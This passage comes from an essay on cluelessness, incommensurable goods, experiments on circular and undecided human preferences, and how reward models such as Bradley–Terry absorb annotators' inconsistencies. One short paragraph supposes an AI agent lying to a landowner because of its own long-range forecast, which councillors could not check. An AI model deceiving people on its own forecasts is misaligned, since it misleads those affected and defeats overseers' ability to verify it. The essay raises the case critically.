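The library does not affect growth, so its value stays at 8. The clinic is better in expectation if p is above 0.45. But one engineer's report points to 0.3 and another's to 0.7, and the council has no reason to trust one more than the other.

| Probability that the town copes | Clinic | Library |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.45 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 8 |

If the council keeps the whole range, neither building is better in expectation. This resembles choosing with a set of utility functions, except that the councillors agree about values and lack a definite probability. Adding a reading garden worth one unit to the library would not settle the choice either, since the library's 9 units would still be between 2 and 18.

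Greaves considers three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an option unless some other option does better at every probability in the range, so it permits both buildings. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other does better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either building is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. If both buildings were simply permitted, the council could pick one as easily as it would pick between two identical buildings.

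Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that the liberal rule, also known as the maximality rule, is in tension with many of the cause rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. If a donation's indirect effects matter most and nobody can assess them, the range of probabilities will be wide, and the rule may permit giving to a much less promising charity, or not giving at all.

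### Replying with a best guess

An orthodox decision theorist would tell the council to pick a probability. At a best guess of 0.5, the clinic's expected value is 10 and the council should build it. An agent that maximizes expected reward also picks a probability, because it needs one number for each plan. Greaves allows that the decision theorist may be right. She also points out that people weigh different kinds of reasons whenever they choose a degree course or decide whether to have children, and that we would think something was wrong with anyone who was always paralysed by such choices.

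But a guess of 0.44 would have favoured the library. If the evidence does not distinguish 0.44 from 0.5, the choice depends on the guess. That is tolerable for a council that has to build something before its grant runs out, but it does not justify telling residents that the clinic is the better bet.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

In the town example, the council at least knew which effect it was uncertain about. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of a longer series of essays, argues that our ignorance usually goes deeper. We describe outcomes too roughly to value them precisely, and we have never thought of some outcomes at all. He calls this unawareness and argues from it in three steps:

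1. To prefer one act to another for impartial reasons, we need grounds to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences everywhere, would rank it higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is rough enough, we have no such grounds.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any act is that rough.

So nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another by comparing their total consequences. In DiGiovanni's view, rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people.

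DiGiovanni rejects the suggestion that the effects we are unaware of cancel out in expectation. He argues that discovering a new effect should change our view of those still undiscovered, so we cannot assume that they balance. Others object that intuitions slightly better than chance would be enough to favour one act over another. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth, and that it is unclear how to weigh those intuitions against other considerations.

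The third step seems the most open to doubt. We do not fully understand everyday decisions either, yet nobody thinks we are helpless in them. DiGiovanni says everyday decisions are different because we know the mechanisms and have a record of success. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) proposes testing this by starting from a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adding sources of uncertainty one at a time. At some point, a justified preference should become an arbitrary one. If nobody can show that this happens before we reach real decisions, the third step is not secure.

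Another response is bracketing: setting aside the effects one cannot assess and choosing by the rest. The council would ignore the effects of growth and build the clinic, by 10 to 8. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) presents this as a new theory of altruistic choice. Its known difficulties include deciding how to divide up the effects, and rankings that can be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

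The result can also depend on whose welfare the council sets aside. Suppose the clinic would make shops move between the town and two villages, and nobody knows which way. Compared with the library, it leaves the town better off by u, the first village by 1 − u and the second by −1 − u, where u may be anything from −10 to 10. The clinic is ahead by 1 if the council sets aside the second village, and behind by 1 if it sets aside the first. For all three places together, the difference is −u, which could be positive or negative, so the council can set aside either village.

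*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a reply to DiGiovanni, answers part of this by comparing the options separately for each person, based on that person's whole prospects. If nobody can tell which option would be better for someone, that person's prospects give no reason to choose either one. This avoids arbitrary groupings and gives weight to the patients who would clearly benefit from a clinic. But someone who chooses this way no longer claims to know which option has the best consequences overall, which is what consequentialism requires her to find.

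### Natural lawyers are ignorant too

Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so ignorance of them is a problem for almost everyone. It may be even worse for people who hold that causing harm is especially wrong. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) describes an argument by Mogensen and William MacAskill that such people face paralysis, because almost anything they do will cause some distant harm.

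This argument mostly does not apply to Finnis, because his rule against damaging a basic good covers what people choose, not remote side effects. Friederich gives a further reason not to blame the person who helped the old lady. That help led to a particular child's birth only because countless other conditions also held, so it is arbitrary to single it out as the cause.

But Finnis also requires people to favour the common good and to pursue their goals efficiently. A council that builds a clinic for the sake of health must have some reason to think the clinic will improve health, and the water supply affects whether it will. Finnis says that the law's limits on "reasonable foresight" come almost entirely from social commitments and moral judgments. This is a reasonable description of negligence law, but it does not tell the council how far ahead to look. Ignorance of long-run consequences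 is a smaller problem for natural lawyers than for consequentialists, because natural lawyers do not claim to find the best outcome, but they still have to deal with it.

### What a perfect predictor could not tell the council

Ignorance and incommensurability can each occur without the other. Suppose the council wants only to minimize deaths in the region over the next thousand years. Deaths can be counted in one unit, but the council has no idea which building would lead to fewer. Now suppose a perfect predictor describes everything that would follow from each building. The council would know how many residents would recover from illness because of the clinic and how many would learn a trade in the library. On Finnis's account, it still could not subtract one benefit from the other.

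There may also be limits to what a predictor could know. Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that there is often no fact about what an unperformed act would have led to. If you had gone to the pub and someone there had tossed a coin, it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The same goes for which children people would have conceived afterwards. He thinks this holds even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, because "if you had gone to the pub" does not specify the millisecond at which you arrived.

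A predictor could still give the council probabilities. If it put the chance that the town copes with growth at 0.52, the clinic's expected value would be 10.8 instead of a range. So as AI systems become better at forecasting, the objection from ignorance should weaken, but Finnis's main objection will remain as strong as before. A very capable agent might deserve the council's trust about what each building would lead to, but no special trust about which result is the greater good.

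Forecasting may improve less than this suggests. DiGiovanni lists the development of superintelligence among the processes we understand too poorly to predict well, and methods that work on familiar problems may fail there. He suggests testing them in fields where people have often found they had overlooked something crucial.

Better foresight would also change which consequences the agent can reasonably ignore. A council that could not have known its clinic would ruin the local pharmacist did nothing unfair to her, but if its agent can foresee her ruin, fairness requires the council to consider it.

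An agent that reasons from distant consequences would also be harder to check. It might lie to the old man about his land because it forecasts great benefits in a hundred years, and the councillors couldn't tell whether the forecast was good. A human official who told the same lie for the same reason would have to admit she was guessing. Finnis's rule against the lie does not depend on the forecast, so the council could hold the agent to it without knowing whether the forecast was right.

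## Experiments on inconsistent and undecided human choices

A person has a utility function only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, and since the 1950s psychologists and economists have tested whether people's choices satisfy them. They mostly use small cash gambles, which they can repeat many times and pay out for real. Such experiments can show whether someone's choices form one ranking, but they provide less evidence about whether health and knowledge share a scale, because a gamble for money doesn't involve choosing between basic goods.

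### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered Harvard students pairs of these five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the tiny difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same students to choose e for its better chance. Someone who does both prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

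Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85, c over d in 80 and d over e in 85, but chose e over a in 85 per cent. Tversky counted a person as preferring a gamble if she chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and he judged that in five cases the pattern was too strong to be chance.

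A second experiment used choices with no expected value to calculate. Students picked between imaginary college applicants whom Tversky had scored for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Of 36 students, he kept the 15 who tended to go by ability only when the gap was large. About 31 per cent of their triples of choices were circular, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from transitive preferences with some random variation. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular. When one was shown his circular choices, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but then called the rule behind them a reasonable way to choose.

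Tversky doubted that this behaviour was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good answer, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the exceptions. The cycles are poor evidence for incommensurable goods, because the students chose in cycles even though the gambles have an obvious common measure in expected value.

### A ranking that changes

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person can produce Tversky's pattern without ever having circular preferences. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day.

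| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Majority voting on the town's three goods produced the same cycle, but here it comes from one woman's choices on different days.

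Regenwetter and colleagues therefore replaced Tversky's majority standard with another test. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, though not always the same one, her choices must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chose x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent and x over z only 70 per cent would fail, because she would have to rank x above y and y above z, and so x above z, at least 80 per cent of the time.

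Six of Tversky's eight students violated this inequality at least once, but only one violated it by more than chance could explain. The student with the 85 per cent figures violated it six times, each time by a small margin. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 sets of results from groups of people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set used updated versions of Tversky's prizes, another gave all five gambles the same expected value, and the third offered goods such as coffees and paperbacks. One student broke the inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did with the goods.

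Regenwetter and colleagues' model allows every possible ranking, but it does not fit every pattern of choices. When they simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected alternatives to the model, their test correctly rejected it in 77 per cent of cases. Their results still only partly support giving each person a utility function. A student may have had one at every moment, but often no single function fits all her choices.

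### The dispute since 2011

In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used data from Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. They compared transitive models with models in which people weigh a difference in chance against a difference in prize, or ignore differences below a threshold. They predicted who would be intransitive from a separate set of each person's choices. The best-fitting model implied circular preferences, by Tversky's majority standard, for two-thirds of those people.

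They put six of Tversky's eight students in this class. For three of the six, however, the winning model still satisfied the inequality from 2011, so a person whose rankings changed could have made the same choices.

Response times are another way to separate circular preferences from mistakes. People decide slowly and make the most mistakes when two options seem nearly equal. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reasoned that a cycle caused by mistakes should contain at least one slow choice. In one older data set, people's choices formed about 21 per cent of the possible cycles, and in 54 per cent of those cycles every choice was fast. In the other data set, the figures were 15 and 90 per cent.

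This simple count doesn't rule out changing rankings, because the adviser on campus would also choose quickly every time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then use a stricter method, which they say excludes every model that combines transitive preferences, stable or changing, with noise. They still find a substantial number of cycles. Their conclusion depends on the well-established link between quick choices and easy ones.

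Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three lotteries in which the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first lottery pays €2, €4 or €9, the second €1, €6 or €8, and the third €3, €5 or €7, with each prize equally likely. All three are worth €5 on average, but in each of those comparisons the favored lottery pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. Someone who always takes the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found that with some of their lotteries a cycle was the most common pattern of choice. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, replied that changing preferences combined with errors could explain their results.

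The later studies make it likely that some people have circular preferences, at least among options that experimenters selected to elicit such preferences. Tversky said that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general.

### Letting people decline to choose

Tversky's students had to pick one gamble from every pair, just as annotators comparing answers for a reward model often have to pick one answer. Regenwetter and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that people facing hard trade-offs are never indifferent or undecided. Forcing a choice hides both indifference and indecision, so it cannot test completeness.

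In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone choosing between lotteries for a small cost. Someone indifferent between the lotteries has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But someone who can already rank the lotteries would also pay if she expected to know her preferences better later.

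Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for choices that people with complete preferences would not make if they also satisfied a weak version of the independence axiom. About half the participants made such choices. In an earlier version of the study, Cettolin and Riedl explained these choices by supposing that people hold several probabilities at once and prefer one prospect to another only if it is better under all of them. They reported that mistakes and regret could not account for the pattern. The council was in this position when its two engineers disagreed, so a gap in preferences like this may come from ignorance rather than from goods that lack a common unit.

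*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) also used money gambles with uncertain odds. About 40 per cent of people said, though rarely, that they could not rank some of the gambles. People chose less consistently when they were forced to choose, and Nielsen and Rigotti find indirect signs of incomplete preferences in up to 98 per cent of people. The 98 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit, since ordinary carelessness also makes choices inconsistent.

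Gaps in preference also appear in choices without risk. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes one such experiment, in which people could report a tie by selecting several options from a menu. Stable preferences, with or without ties and gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of participants. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and seldom by contradicting themselves when they did choose. Transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard theory did.

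Some people respond to a hard choice by randomizing. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, trace this to three sources: a person may be indifferent, may be hedging because she prefers a mixture to either option, or may be unable to rank the options. Their method identifies choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. They found that these include many of the choices that conflict with expected utility theory.

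Even so, it is hard to infer from people's indecision that their options are incomparable. The table shows how people would be expected to behave under each of four explanations for their hesitation.

| Why the person hesitates | Does a small improvement to one option settle it? | Would she pay a little to postpone? |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | Yes | No |
| She lacks information | Often not | Yes, if she expects to learn more |
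| She has a slight preference but makes slips | It makes one choice a little likelier | No |
| The options are incomparable | No | Perhaps |

Each test can rule out indifference, but neither reliably separates someone who lacks information from someone facing incomparable options. Although careful experiments can give people all the facts about a lottery, nobody could give the council all the facts about a clinic.

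### Asking people about small improvements

The small-improvement argument relies on what people would say about a library with and without a reading garden. In 2017, Messerli and Reuter published what they call the first empirical study of such hard cases. A significant majority of participants violated transitivity, as a councillor would if she called the clinic and the plain library equally good but denied that the library with a garden she wanted was better than the clinic.

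Messerli and Reuter also devised a test of whether people regard the options as incomparable. In some hard cases people did not, and their answers fitted parity or rough equality better. This favours Chang's account of hard choices over the new natural lawyers' as a description of how people ordinarily judge.

The experimental evidence does not support all of Chang's claims. *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017) reports further experiments, which found that most people violate transitivity only under certain conditions. The experiments also cast doubt on the claim that it is inappropriate to settle a hard choice at random. Chang treats the wrongness of a coin toss as a mark of parity, so if ordinary people see nothing wrong with one, either they do not recognize parity or the mark is unreliable. The experiments can't determine which, because people may be wrong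 about when a coin toss is reasonable.

### Trading lives in a war

The cash experiments leave out the choices that matter most to Finnis, in which someone must give up one serious value for another. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked people what would be morally right in a series of war dilemmas. These resemble the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway tram by sacrificing one, but the researchers varied how many people would have to die to save others and allowed intermediate answers.

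The researchers tested the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a standard from economics. In an invented dilemma, an army can save its soldiers by an attack that kills up to 100 civilians. A participant says that 40 civilians should die when each death saves one soldier, but that none should die when each death saves two. Her second answer ranks no deaths above 40 deaths with 80 soldiers saved, which is surely better than 40 deaths with 40 saved. This contradicts her first answer, which ranked 40 deaths with 40 saved above no deaths.

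Guzmán and colleagues report that people's moral judgments satisfied the axiom and that many of these judgments were compromises. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat implies that a utility function can represent choices of this kind if they satisfy the axiom.

This consistency counts against the natural law account in one respect. Finnis and Grisez hold that people who claim to weigh benefits against harms have already made up their minds. But people who merely dwelt on whatever supported a favoured answer would have no particular reason to stay consistent as the harm to people changed. Finnis cannot reply that only one basic good, life, was at stake, because he holds that options within a single good can also be incommensurable.

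But the compromises are awkward for utilitarians too. If every life counts equally and each civilian death saves two soldiers, all 100 civilians should die. Any fixed rate of exchange between civilians and soldiers implies sacrificing either all of the civilians or none, except at the exact break-even point. People who chose to sacrifice only some were therefore not applying a fixed rate, though a utility function in which each further death counts for more than the last can represent their choices.

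Psychologists disagree about how people reach these judgments. In UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, Leda Cosmides suggests that natural selection favoured an ability to partially satisfy several duties. Joshua Greene, who explains moral judgment as a contest between emotion and deliberate reasoning, criticized the study. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue that no version of his theory can explain consistent compromises.

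Psychological evidence would not settle whether the goods are commensurable, whichever side it seemed to support. Finnis denies that facts about what people value, or about where they disagree, settle what is good. So he can discount the consistency of these judgments, but he cannot then cite people's hesitation over other choices as evidence for his own view. Consistency also proves little about the goods, because a participant would satisfy the axiom by always letting all 100 civilians die or by never letting any die.

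## What a reward model does with inconsistent judgments

In laboratory studies of choice, some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and many say they are undecided when experimenters allow it. Annotators probably do the same when they compare answers for an AI developer. The developer still needs one score for every answer, so converting choices into scores has to resolve these inconsistencies somehow.

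### The Bradley–Terry model

Most developers fit their scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the responses' scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 and a gap of 2 gives 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

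Small cases are easy to work by hand, because under the best-fitting scores each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

The formula treats whatever the scores cannot explain as random error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses such "noisily rational" models, in which people have a definite utility for each option and pick the better one more reliably when the gap between the utilities is larger. A parameter represents the chooser's reliability, but we can infer only the product of that parameter and the gap from people's choices. If 57 per cent of annotators pick the clinic, they may be careful people who see little difference between the plans or careless people who see a large one.

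### A cycle that vanishes

Suppose annotators compare each pair of the town's buildings 30 times. They prefer the clinic to the library 20 times, the library to the theatre 20 times, and the theatre to the clinic 20 times. Each building then wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, 20 against one building and 10 against the other.

Since all three have the same number of wins, they get the same score, and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The scores would be the same if the annotators had tossed a coin each time. An agent trained on them would have no reason to prefer any of the buildings, so a slight difference from elsewhere in the data, such as a higher reward for longer plans, could decide which one the town gets.

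### A preference that nobody had

The small-improvement case goes wrong in the opposite way. Suppose the annotators pick the library with the reading garden over the plain library 90 per cent of the time, but split evenly when they compare the clinic with either library. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the library with the garden wins 140 times, the clinic 100 and the plain library 60. The best-fitting scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58 respectively.

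| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Library with garden over plain library | 90% | 76% |
| Library with garden over clinic | 50% | 64% |
| Clinic over plain library | 50% | 64% |

The annotators preferred one library to the other but split evenly between each library and the clinic. The fitted scores understate the preference between the libraries and add a preference between the clinic and each library. No other scores would reproduce all the choices, because the even splits would require both libraries to have the clinic's score, which would leave no preference between them.

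The size of the invented preference also depends on which questions the developers asked. If they had collected ten times as many comparisons between the two libraries, and no more involving the clinic, the model would predict 73 per cent instead of 64 for the library with the garden over the clinic. This gap comes from neither the designers' commitments nor the annotators', contrary to the claim in the reconstructed objection to a single reward that a gap between two different goods must come from one or the other. Nobody decided that a garden makes a library better than a clinic, so the complaint that nobody with authority chose the weights applies with more force.

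### Ties and undecided answers

Developers could let annotators say that they cannot decide, but the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for that answer. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the model favours the option with the higher score unless the scores are exactly equal. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard ways to handle a tie: count it as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or leave it out.

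How developers count ties affects the model's predictions. Suppose every annotator answers "cannot decide" whenever the clinic is one of the options. Counting half a win for each side gives the figures in the table. Counting a full win for both doubles the weight of the ties, and the predicted probability that the library with the garden is preferred to the clinic falls to 60 per cent. If the developers leave the ties out, no comparisons involve the clinic, so its score could be anything.

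Statisticians have extended the model to give ties their own probability, but the extended versions still assign each option a single score and make ties most likely when the scores are close. In these versions, "cannot decide" therefore means "about equal", an interpretation the garden example rules out.

Annotators often call a tie when they are allowed to. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, two human annotators gave the same verdict in only 44 per cent of cases, but they picked opposite winners in just 10 per cent. In the rest, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

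*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly reward models favour one answer when annotators call a tie. It trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority verdicts in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of answers. Where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79 per cent. Where most annotators had called a tie, it still gave 66 per cent. That figure slightly exaggerates the model's overconfidence on ties, because the favoured answer is by definition the one with the higher score, so its probability cannot fall below 50 per cent. But a larger published reward model gave 84 and 76 per cent, so it hardly distinguished a tie from a clear win. Training on each annotator's verdict separately, instead of the majority's, lowered the smaller model's figures to 67 and 58 per cent.

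### Disagreement between people

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often annotators disagree. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39 per cent of pairs, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24 per cent.

Few of these disputes look like mistakes. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand and attributed 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases partly to the length of the answers. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common factors, while errors in the answers contributed to 14 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases.

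Filtering can remove such disputes from the data before training starts. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. They propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range when people disagree. Their models were clearly better than standard ones at distinguishing disagreement from agreement.

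### Disagreement within one person

A person can also disagree with herself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The rest may include people who moved to "about the same" without reversing their choice. Because "slightly better" judgments proved unstable, the paper tested its models only on cases where somebody had called one answer much better, which excludes the close choices that matter most here.

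*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people rated items from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

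They sorted 44 such conflicts over identical items by likely cause. They judged that in 25 cases the annotator had no real opinion, and that in 14 she had made one up on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. A reader could find that answer balanced or evasive.

These are ratings, so some of the conflicts may come from people who use the scale loosely but would always pick the same answer from a pair. But the errors did not cancel out. In the dataset on harmful requests, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. A model that treats inconsistency as random error would not account for this pattern.

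The town can hold a vote if residents disagree about the clinic, but if one annotator wavers because she has no opinion, developers should give her answers less weight or ask a better question. Ghafouri and colleagues have no separate category for someone who understands both plans, cares about both goods and finds neither plan better. Her answers would vary too, and their method would probably class them as made up on the spot, although neither she nor the question is at fault.

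### Cycles in preference data

Finding a cycle takes at least three answers to the same question, and each example in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 has two. Cycle rates are easier to find for the AI judges that some developers use in place of human annotators. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7 per cent of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent.

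Some developers look for cycles so they can remove them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry model a smooth stand-in for noisy, partly intransitive data. Its developers check the annotations against a trusted reward model and correct or down-weight the choices that conflict with it.

Cycles can also arise even when nobody's own preferences are circular, as when each of the town's three goods favored a different building. These are called Condorcet cycles, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when there are no exact ties, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if the pooled preferences contain no such cycle.

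If scores match the majority's preferences, those preferences cannot contain a cycle, because no score can be higher than itself. Now suppose a cycle has more than three answers, in which the first beats the second and the second beats the third. If the third beats the first, those three form a cycle. Otherwise the first beats the third, and dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this always ends in a cycle of three. So if no three answers form a cycle, the majority's preferences are transitive, and developers can score each answer by its place in the order.

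Liu and colleagues then asked how likely a cycle is. With three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of rankings produce one. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The proof assumes at least three annotators, each with a strict ranking of all the answers. It also assumes that the rankings are independent random draws, and that no answer's popularity exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor.

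This result does not support the conclusion that reward models cannot represent human preferences. One cycle among thousands of possible answers is enough for the theorem, and a single score might still order nearly all the other pairs correctly. The assumption about popularity also implies that as the number of answers grows, more and more of them must be almost equally popular, so close votes become common, but real annotators mostly agree that a coherent answer is better than gibberish.

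Another of their examples may be more worrying, because it involves no cycle. Applied to the town, two annotators rank the clinic first, the theatre second and the library third. Three others rank the library first, the clinic second and the theatre third. The library beats each of the other buildings by three votes to two. But the clinic wins seven of its ten comparisons and the library only six, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the clinic first.

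The gap between them is about 0.3, the same as in the town's original scores. A gap of that size is supposed to mean that 57 per cent of annotators would pick the clinic, but here 40 per cent would. So the gap may not accurately measure even the annotators' preferences.

### Models without a single score

Several methods do not use scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the next stage as a search for an equilibrium, in which two language models compete to produce the answers people prefer until neither can improve its chances by changing its strategy alone.

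For the cycle of buildings, the equilibrium is to propose each one a third of the time, because any other mixture would lose to some rival more often than not. For the garden case, the best strategies are the clinic, the library with the garden, or any mixture of the two, but never the plain library. Sen's rule allows the same two buildings. But the method still has the agent pick one of them without telling the council that the annotators were evenly split.

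The general preference model changes how developers represent answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a list of numbers. With two numbers, x and y, the quantity that replaces the gap between scores is

s(A over B) = x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B

If y is 1 for every answer, s is x_A − x_B, the Bradley–Terry gap. But x and y can also be the coordinates of an arrow on a clock face. If each arrow is about 0.89 long, with the clinic's pointing to twelve o'clock, the library's to eight and the theatre's to four, then s is 0.69 for each step round the cycle. The logistic function turns 0.69 into two-thirds, so the model reproduces the annotators' choices exactly. With four numbers per answer, the model could also represent the clinic tying with both libraries and still beating an empty site.

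On artificial data built to contain cycles, this model was right every time, while Bradley–Terry was right 50 to 63 per cent of the time. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent when built on a small language model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 when built on a larger one. In a further test, language models trained on its judgments won more comparisons in all twelve settings, but they wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in ten of the twelve.

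Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine the arrows with an ordinary score because arrows alone cannot always represent one answer that beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, with the larger base model, their hybrid scored 70.95 per cent, compared with 70.10 for the plain score and 70.08 for the arrows alone. They stress the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.51 per cent against 73.53, but those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, in which the lead would be one question.

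Such small gains may mean that people's judgments contain few cycles, but the test is also poorly suited to detecting them. In most of it, a model picks the best of four answers where one is clearly right, and a single scale works well for that.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also mentions the possibility of using intervals as utilities. The clinic might get the range from 5 to 9, the plain library 6 and the library with the garden 7, and the agent would rank two buildings only if their ranges did not overlap. Unlike Nash learning, this leaves the clinic unranked against either library, and the agent could use the overlap as a signal to ask the council.

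### From judgments to goods

These results don't support the natural law premise that the basic goods have no common scale. When one scale fits human judgments badly, that is evidence only about the judgments. Sometimes it isn't even evidence that the judgments lack a scale, since the five annotators' majority preferences form a ranking that the Bradley–Terry formula misses.

A Condorcet cycle shows that no set of scores matches the pooled judgments, but each person who contributes to it may have a complete ranking. They may all believe, against Finnis, that health and knowledge can be measured in a common unit, and disagree only about how much of one is worth how much of the other. When a single person's judgments are inconsistent, fatigue, a change of wording or the lack of any opinion could explain it as well as incommensurability could. Most of the recorded disputes are about length and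 formatting, not health and knowledge.

A good fit would not refute the premise either. If a company told its annotators to put health first whenever a plan would save lives, a single score would closely fit their choices between clinics and libraries, but only because they all followed the same instruction.

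## Whether language models rank goods on one scale

Developers build a reward model to score every answer on one scale. The language model trained with it may not rank goods that way, because reward shapes a model's dispositions without necessarily becoming its goal. Researchers have tested this by asking language models to choose between outcomes and checking whether one utility function fits their choices. In these studies, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often than the alternative.

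### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, so a model that always answered "A" would count as undecided.

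They then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

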